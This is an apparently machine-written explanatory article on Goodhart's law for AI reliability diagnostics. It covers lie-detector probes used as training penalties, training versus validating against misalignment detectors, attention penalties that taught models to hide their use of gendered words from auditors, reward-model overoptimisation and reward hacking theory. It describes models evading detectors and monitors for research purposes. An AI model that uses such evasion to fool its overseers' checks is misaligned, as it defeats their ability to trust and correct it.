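# When a detection signal becomes a training target: Goodhart's law and reliability diagnostics

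## Diagnostics, training targets and certificates

A reliability diagnostic is a measurable signal that people use to judge whether they can trust an AI model or one of its answers. One example is low calibration error, which means that the model's stated confidence closely matches how often it is right. Others are agreement between several answers to the same question and a lie detector that flags nothing. Developers now also train models on such signals, and a signal that training has pushed towards a good value may no longer indicate reliability as it did before. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law.

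Suppose researchers build a lie detector for an existing language model. It reads the model's internal state and sounds an alarm when the model asserts something false that it has the information to get right. In tests on conversations where the researchers already know which statements are lies, the detector catches nine lies in ten and seldom goes off on honest statements. For that model, silence is decent evidence of honesty. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every alarm, and after a while the alarms stop. The model may have stopped lying, or it may still lie in a way the detector misses. The detector is silent in both cases, and the nine-in-ten figure doesn't help tell them apart because it describes the model before training. The research organisation FAR.AI has trained models with a lie detector in the loop and obtained both outcomes.

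In this example, the detector's reading is the *diagnostic*, and honesty is the *underlying property* it is meant to indicate. The *signature* of a property is the reading a diagnostic normally gives when the property is present, which here is silence. A *training target* is any quantity that training raises or lowers, directly or indirectly. A *certificate* is a diagnostic result that somebody accepts as sufficient evidence that the property holds. Honest models normally leave the detector silent, but silence is good evidence of honesty only while dishonest models rarely produce it, and training on the alarm can make them produce it often.

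### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for measures of the money supply, as a manageable proxy for inflation, which they really wanted to control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most stably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

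Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first paper to refer to it. The law holds that a stable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Writing about audit in British universities in 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin.

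Strathern's sentence makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Goodhart's wording suits machine learning better, because training on a signal has sometimes also produced the property the signal was meant to indicate. The monetary relationships broke because people responded to the policy; financial institutions, for instance, could invent new kinds of asset. The same failure can occur in a neural network without any such motive, because training moves its parameters in whatever direction improves the score. Goodhart also wrote that authorities that have set a target want to show they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the outcome when they see it. This applies equally to AI developers.

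### Reading a detector

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word in the text it processes. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a statement is a lie. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. If they then train the model further, they can keep the probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or retrain it on the new activations (a refitted probe).

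A detector flags a case when its score passes a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every bad case scores above every good one.

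Each of these figures describes a detector on a particular set of cases from a particular model, and further training changes the model. The figures also don't reflect how common the bad cases are, which matters a great deal when someone wants a certificate.

### Watching, training and certifying

People who only monitor a model read the signal without feeding it back into training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave far outside that task. The experimenters asked each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, 72 open-ended questions and labelled it dangerous if more than 6% of the scoreable answers were misaligned. They set this limit using only calibration data, well above a noise floor of about 1.4%, or one answer in 72. Crossing the limit gives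 a person a reason to intervene but does not itself change the model.

*Training* on the signal uses it to change the model, while *certifying* uses it to support a claim about a finished model. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview makes a claim of this kind. It examines possible pathways to serious harm and ends with an overall assessment of the risk. A certificate in the strict sense is the extreme case, where a single reading of the signal decides whether the claim holds.

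A thought experiment in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) shows how much it can matter whether a test is used for training or for validation. Suppose that only 10% of a lab's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one, meaning a model with the goals its developers intended. The lab has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a tiny change to its parameters would let any failing model pass. If the lab trains with a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the resulting model to be aligned about 10% of the time, because the tiny change is the easiest way to make a failing model pass. If the lab instead saves the test for the end, discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, the model it keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned. Of 1,000 models, 90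 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, as would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

The 50% figure follows from arithmetic, but the 10% figure is, as MacDermott says, a judgement about where training would go. Passing is a poor certificate even when the test is right nine times in ten, because a model that passes still has only a 50% chance of being aligned. If only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass, a passing model would have a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter added that a lab's ideas may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying again helps less.

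A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions the clean split between training and validation, arguing that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, so developers are choosing which ones to keep out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cautiously favours training on some proxies, but grants that a proxy is much more useful for evaluation if it has not been used in training. A *held-out diagnostic* is one that had no influence on training or on the choice of model. MacDermott's end-of-training test is not held out in this sense, because it was used to choose the model.

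### How a signal enters training

The most direct way to train on a diagnostic is to add it to the loss, the number that training lowers step by step. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target answers in a dataset (*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, 2025). A developer can add a multiple of a probe's score to this loss. Because a probe is a simple function, calculus gives the change in the model's parameters that lowers the score fastest.

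A signal can also serve as a *reward*. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, a function scores each one, and training raises the average score. The detector's score reaches the model, but usually no information about how the detector computed it. Developers often subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

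Here $\pi$ is the model, $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over outputs $y$ sampled from $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model.

A lie detector can also influence the *labels for preference data*. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which the better one is marked. Developers either raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, or fit a reward model to the pairs and run reinforcement learning on its scores. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law explains that a reward model is already a proxy, used because careful human checking of every answer would cost too much. If the detector influences which response is marked as better, its output becomes part of the training signal,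 even if nobody runs the detector again.

A *data filter* looks more like housekeeping. Suppose a team samples answers from its model, drops every answer that sets off the lie detector, and fine-tunes on the rest. Nobody has written a reward. But assign $R(y)=1$ to each answer that survives and 0 to each that does not, and the reinforcement-learning gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

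$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

Answers with zero reward drop out of the average, leaving, up to a constant factor, the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining answers. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) makes this argument for filtering by correctness, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats the removal of bad examples as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning. With a lie detector as the filter, the model learns from both honest answers and the lies the detector missed. The two gradients match exactly only while the data come from the current model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* adds that training without negative examples keeps the model close to the source of its data, which limits how much it can change in one round. Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering loosen that limit.

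The *choice among checkpoints* changes no parameters, but it favours whichever model scores well on the signal, whatever the reason. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some providers publish only their best score. Any measured score contains noise, so the highest of several scores is on average too high, even if the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about ±20 points, so a provider that published only the higher one would have gained 17 points by luck.

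*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that the bias persists even when nobody has trained on the test questions and each model takes the test once. The bias is often small, though. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) concludes that hidden selection matters for only a small subset of the score gaps that would otherwise be clear. Versions of one model tend to agree on most test items, which leaves less independent noise to select from. OpenAI's analysis also suggests that selection applies only mild pressure, since picking the best of *n* answers increases the KL divergence only with the logarithm of *n*. In OpenAI's older work on summarisation, reinforcement learning reached a divergence that best-of-*n* selection would need about 60,000 samples to match.

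Developers choose checkpoints on safety measures too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends stopping fine-tuning before a model's answers drift towards misalignment. In its medical experiments, 11 of 12 models had a safe stopping point, on average after 38.6% of the progress on the loss. This may well be good practice, but an alignment measure that was used to choose a model is no longer independent evidence that the model is aligned. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the commentator nostalgebraist makes this complaint about one lab's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The lab ran the same evaluations on many snapshots and used the results to steer training. nostalgebraist infers that the lab continued until enough evaluations passed, though the card does not state this, in which case any model it released would pass by construction.

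Detection signals can also enter training by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by Redwood Research, describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that assign rewards could see the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. A grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily reward it, so exposure alone does not show that the reasoning changed.

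### Uncertainty measures as training signals

Within a few years, measures of uncertainty have gone from diagnostics to training targets. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys the change. Traditionally, a confidence score came after the model had finished its answer and helped the reader judge how far to rely on it. Researchers then began using such scores while the model was still answering, for example to weight votes among several lines of reasoning or to decide when to call a search engine.

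Other researchers built uncertainty estimates into training, and Zhang and colleagues collect examples that cover most of the routes above. Krishnan and colleagues (2024) changed the loss to favour higher uncertainty on predictions that turn out wrong. Gan and colleagues (2025) filtered data by the estimated probability that the reasoning was correct. Van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) turned a model's own confidence scores into preference pairs, without human labels. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used confidence as the reward.

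These methods differ in whether the training signal depends on correctness. Krishnan and colleagues' loss depends on which predictions were wrong, whereas a pure confidence reward has no such check. A model can earn that reward by solving more problems or by becoming more confident in the same wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report that maximising confidence has significantly improved reasoning, but warn that it can reinforce errors where confidence is miscalibrated.

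## How training on a signal can leave the property unchanged

Training can improve a diagnostic score in three ways. With *real improvement*, the model gains the property itself, so more of its answers are correct or honest. With a *substitute cause*, the model produces the signature in some other way. Suppose good answers tend to be long because a well-informed writer has more to say. A model rewarded for length can pad its answers, and the word count will be accurate even though the answers are no better informed. With a *broken reading*, training changes the model so that the instrument no longer measures the property correctly. For example, a probe detects a property from one particular pattern of activations. If training moves the information into a different pattern, which is easy when the gradient runs through the probe, a low score no longer means that the information is absent.

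A substitute cause and a broken reading need different repairs. Refitting a probe to the changed model can fix a broken reading, but if a model has learned to pad its answers, a better way of counting words won't make the padding informative. The three cases aren't sharply separated, and one training run can involve all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are reliable. The signal passes 95% of the reliable answers and 20% of the unreliable ones, so 760 reliable and 40 unreliable answers pass, and 95% of the answers that pass are reliable. Two developers then train on the signal. In run A, training raises the pass rate of unreliable answers to 95% and changes nothing else. In run B, training makes 150 of the unreliable answers reliable and does not change either pass rate.

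| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable answers | 800 | 800 | 950 |
| Reliable answers that pass | 760 | 760 | 902.5 |
| Unreliable answers that pass | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| Overall pass rate | 80% | 95% | 91% |
| Reliability of a passing answer | 95% | 80% | 99% |

Run A has the higher pass rate, so a developer who compared the two by the signal would choose the model that had not improved. Before training, the odds that an answer was reliable were 4 to 1, and a pass multiplied them by 95/20, or 4.75, to give 19 to 1. Run A reduces that multiplier to 1, so passing and failing answers are both 80% likely to be reliable, which is the base rate. Run B keeps the multiplier at 4.75 and raises the starting odds to 19 to 1, so a pass now gives odds of about 90 to 1.

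Real runs are likely to fall somewhere between runs A and B. Suppose training makes 75 unreliable answers reliable and also raises the pass rate of the remaining unreliable ones to 60%. The overall pass rate is again about 91%, nearly the same as in run B, so the pass rate alone could not distinguish the two runs. The model now gives 875 reliable answers, more than before training, but only 92% of its passing answers are reliable, a smaller share than before. Someone who graded 100 passing answers by hand would find, on average, 5 unreliable ones before training, 20 after run A, 1 after run B and 8 after the mixed run.

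### Penalising attention to forbidden words

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced misleading attention weights. An attention layer gives each input word a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the words' vectors. Many researchers took a large weight as a sign that the model relied on that word. On that view, an auditor could look at the weights on "she" or "Mr." to check for gender bias in a model that sorts job applicants.

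For each task the experimenters listed forbidden words and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the word is forbidden and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the share of attention on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when that share is zero and grows without limit as the share approaches 1, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The experimenters chose tasks that a model cannot do well without the forbidden words. In one, the model read a short biography and had to decide whether the subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The experimenters had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to make gender a useful clue. In another, the model had to identify the subject's gender, and the labels came directly from the pronouns.

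One of the networks was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text word by word in both directions before applying attention. In the occupation task, a penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ cut its attention to gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. In the gender task, attention fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of one percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%. BERT, a larger transformer model, gave similar results.

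Pruthi and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that the models still used the forbidden words. First, they trained comparison models on texts with those words removed. In the gender task, the comparison LSTM reached only 63.3%, so a model with perfect accuracy must have been using the pronouns. This evidence is weaker for the occupation task, where the comparison model scored 93.3%, only about three points below the model trained with the words. Second, they took the finished gender models and set the attention on forbidden words to exactly zero. The LSTM still got more than 99% right because it had copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words before attention was applied. A simpler network that could not do this fell to about 50%. It had kept tiny attention weights on the pronouns and made their vectors much larger, so the pronouns still affected the output. In sequence-to-sequence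 tasks, models that differed only in their random starting values learned different workarounds, so an auditor could not have prepared for one in particular.

The penalty sometimes changed the model's behaviour. In one task, models judged the sentiment of a film review placed next to an irrelevant sentence, and the penalty applied to attention on the review. With $\lambda=1$, the simple network's attention to the review fell from 48.4% to 8.7%, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing. The network's attention seems to have fallen because it used the review less. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that their smaller networks had too few parameters to satisfy both the task and the penalty. BERT kept its accuracy above 90% on the same task with almost no attention on the review.

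The attention readings also misled people. Three graduate students looked at biographies with the attended words highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the examples from the original LSTM and for none from the penalised one, which had learned to move attention away only from gendered words. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the penalised model 2.67 and the original 3.00. In a parallel experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained attention to differ as much as possible from that of the original model. This mostly concentrated the weight on a single uninformative word, and the students gave those highlights a score of 1.00.

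Attention was a questionable signal from the start, and Pruthi and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary attention weights explain anything. Their setup also made a workaround likely, because the task loss rewarded using the same words that the penalty was meant to suppress. The experiment shows how easily a network can satisfy both the task loss and the penalty, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens when the property is about as easy to learn as the workaround.

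### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. They imagine a regulator who cannot see the goal and so accepts every state of the world in which the proxy exceeds a threshold.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest scores tend to have high quality and lucky errors as well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. For a property $V$ and an independent noise term, both normally distributed with mean zero, and a measured score $M=V+\text{noise}$,

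$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid M=m] = m\cdot\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the property has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, an answer's expected quality is 0.8 times its score. An answer that scores 5 has an expected quality of 4, and one that scores 10 has an expected quality of 8. The shortfall grows with the score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it occurs with every inexact metric. It is also the easiest to correct for, since anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score.

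In *extremal* failure, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the property does not hold. The metric may have been a simplification that worked well enough on ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may behave differently in that range, as when wind speed stops depending on height in the usual way above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

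*Causal* failure requires an intervention. Test scores correlate with knowledge, but a teacher who alters the scores does not change what students know. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. They also describe interventions on a shared cause, such as training students in general test-taking skill. This raises scores on two different tests, but scores on one then predict scores on the other less well, because the remaining differences between students come mostly from other factors.

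In *adversarial* failure, a second agent with its own goals exploits the regulator's choice of metric. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect the money.

The four variants do not match the three routes one to one, because the variants explain why a relationship fails, while the routes describe what has happened to the model. Regressional error can accompany real improvement, in which case the score merely exaggerates the gain. Extremal failure can involve a substitute cause, such as answers that grow past any useful length, or a broken reading, if activations drift outside the range used to fit the probe. Padding to earn a length reward is almost purely metric manipulation. Training with the attention penalty also manipulated the metric, but it broke the reading by rearranging the network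 behind the instrument. An adversarial model could use either a substitute cause or a broken reading, whichever served its goals. Gradient descent can also produce a broken reading without having any goals, so a broken reading is not by itself evidence of an adversary.

### Overoptimisation curves

When the error is purely regressional, the property keeps rising with the score, but experiments often show a worse result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

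The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for choosing the best of $n$ samples and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and between proxies. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

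They use the four variants of Goodhart's law to interpret the two coefficients. Regressional error makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, which affects $\alpha$. They attribute the decline, governed by $\beta$, mainly to extremal failure, in which the model's answers leave the range the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, so the larger model did not overoptimise more.

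Adding a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. Their gold standard was also a model, so the curves leave out any difference between what human graders mark as good and what people really want.

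In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) ran a small replication in which the true score came from running each program's tests rather than from a model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, to write short Python programs. The reward came from a simple model that scored each program on its surface features and structure. They had fitted this model to 1,600 programs with known test results and then frozen it. Over 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The true score reached 0.617 in its best stretch but ended at 0.063, by which time the language model was writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens.

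Measuring from the peak probably exaggerates the fall, because the peak is the best of many noisy stretches. Even a run that used the test results as its reward finished at 0.460, after a best stretch of 0.687. Comparing final scores is safer, and the gap is still large, at 0.063 against 0.460. In a further run, Reddy and Karmakar refitted the same weak reward model every 25 steps on test results for a tenth of the recent programs, and the real score ended at 0.397. When a language model judge supplied the labels instead, it ended at 0.288. These are single runs with a deliberately weak reward model, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

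The same paper contains cases in which real quality did not collapse. A search over about ten billion possible small programs used learned scorers to pick the best of up to 4,096 candidates. With a weak scorer, real quality levelled off, slipping from a peak of 0.191 to 0.184, a difference that could easily be chance. With a stronger scorer, it was still rising at the end. Real quality often rises and then falls under optimisation pressure, but that pressure alone does not guarantee a fall.

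### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether the curve turns down depends partly on how often the signal is wrong by a huge amount. A score can be treated as the sum of the property and an error. If both are normally distributed, an extremely high score most likely comes from both being fairly large. If huge errors are much more common than hugely good answers, it most likely comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error. Huge errors can be this common when the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

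Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes by what happens as the selection threshold on the score keeps rising. In the benign case, the correlation between score and property falls to zero among the selected cases, but the property still goes to its maximum. In the weak case, the expected property stays below its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use "strong" differently, for an effect in which the correlation among the selected cases turns negative.

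For a normally distributed property and error, the effect is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this even when the two depend on each other, provided that they are jointly normal and the property has the larger variance. With covariance $c$ between them, the expected property above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$m\cdot\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)+c}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(\text{noise})+2c},$$

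which reduces to the regressional formula when $c=0$. With the variances of 4 and 1 from before, a covariance of 1 lowers the fraction from 0.80 to 0.71.

The results differ for distributions with other tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the property is uniform between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of it. If the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection helps up to a point and then makes no further difference. If it follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the expected property rises, falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. From such cases they derive a rough limit on how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and property, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be harmful. With 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.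 These limits don't apply to all distributions, because when they also gave the property a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error's, harm appeared only when selecting about one in four million.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed error there are models with arbitrarily high reward, almost no divergence from the starting model and no more real value than it had. Such a model almost always behaves normally but very rarely gives an answer with a gigantic error. Under a heavy tail, these answers were not especially rare in the starting model, so making them slightly more frequent adds little divergence and a great deal of reward. If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of the property, and the property has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the real value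 grow without bound. The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad solutions exist but does not show that training would find them.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on networks with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high reward. A model that gave the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for about 13 nats (natural-logarithm units) of divergence, a very small gain for so large a change. That is mildly reassuring for ordinary reward models, but Kwa and colleagues think their independence assumption probably fails in practice.

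Training on the signal can lower the property when the error depends on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which worse answers tend to have larger errors. The expected property falls to zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail. In another construction, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the expected property goes to minus infinity.

Many reliability diagnostics are bounded. An agreement rate or a probe's score, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so its error cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward among the ways to prevent the catastrophic case. But run A in the worked example used a signal with only two values and still gained nothing. On a pass-or-fail signal, any error makes the score too high for an unreliable answer and too low for a reliable one, so the error is never independent of the property. These theorems also assume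 that each output has a fixed error and that optimisation only favours some outputs over others. In a broken reading, however, the error on the same output changes as the model trains.

### Is there a proxy that cannot fail?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can be crude but safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy, or way of behaving, above another while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Increasing an unhackable proxy can never decrease the true reward.

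They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

That holds only while the robot must choose a definite set of rooms. If it can act at random, it could clean only the attic, half of the time, or always clean only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, while their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that it includes every small variation of some policy, then any unhackable proxy either ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward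 does or treats them all as equal. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some small step always raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help.

For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a developer's proxy is one of these. Both results assume finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A neural network's parameters vary almost continuously, so the negative result seems more relevant to training.

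However, this result only concerns what is possible. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misjudges are ones that training would never reach, and Skalse and colleagues write that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical one. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimising it fully leads to less true reward than that policy earned. Safe proxies are possible under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy can produce one. But the standard is low enough that Run A would meet it, since its model was no worse after training than before.

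### Stopping before the fall

Even if most proxies can fail, a developer can still try to stop training before the true reward drops. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained policies in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks with up to 512 states, on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped as they increased the optimisation pressure.

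Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it from the interior raises both rewards. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one. Each further face forces another turn that could lower the true reward, so the risk grows with the amount of optimisation and with the angle between the two rewards.

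From this they derive a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert .$$

The numerator is the gain in expected proxy reward from one policy to the next, and the denominator is how far the policy moved in the space of action frequencies. $R_1$ is the proxy reward, restricted to the directions in which policies can move. While this slope is above the limit, every candidate true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy must rise too. At least one of them would start to fall once the slope drops below the limit.

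In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the environment. The rule guards against the worst candidate objective. The real objective is usually not the worst one, so further training would have helped in many runs.

The guarantee holds only if $\theta$ really is an upper bound on the angle. If $\theta$ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The proofs also assume finite environments, and for a language model one could at best estimate the action frequencies from samples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommended using a separate alignment measure to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues also needs information from outside the proxy's own curve, because the bound on the angle cannot be read from that curve, just as the pass rate could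 not distinguish run B from the mixed run. They suggest estimating the bound from the way the proxy was learned, or by evaluating the true reward directly, for instance with expert judgement.

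## Calibration error as a target

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists check this with a reliability diagram. They sort a person's forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and plot how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's midpoint. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the 45-degree line. Researchers can draw the same diagram for a language model by treating its stated confidence in each answer as a forecast that the answer is correct.

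*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts and $B_m$ is the set of forecasts in bin $m$. $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average forecast in the bin, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those forecasts for which the event happened.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 days, 27 of which turn out rainy, and 10% on the other 70, 3 of which turn out rainy. All of A's forecasts fall in one bin, where the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 30%, so A's ECE is 0. B's forecasts fall in two bins, where it rained 90% and 4.3% of the time. B was too cautious in both, and its ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.07. A has the lower ECE even though its forecasts don't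 distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better, and here A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.061. If $n_k$ forecasts have the value $f_k$, it rained on a share $o_k$ of those days, and $\bar o$ is the overall share of rainy days, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

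| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.005 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.154 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.061 |

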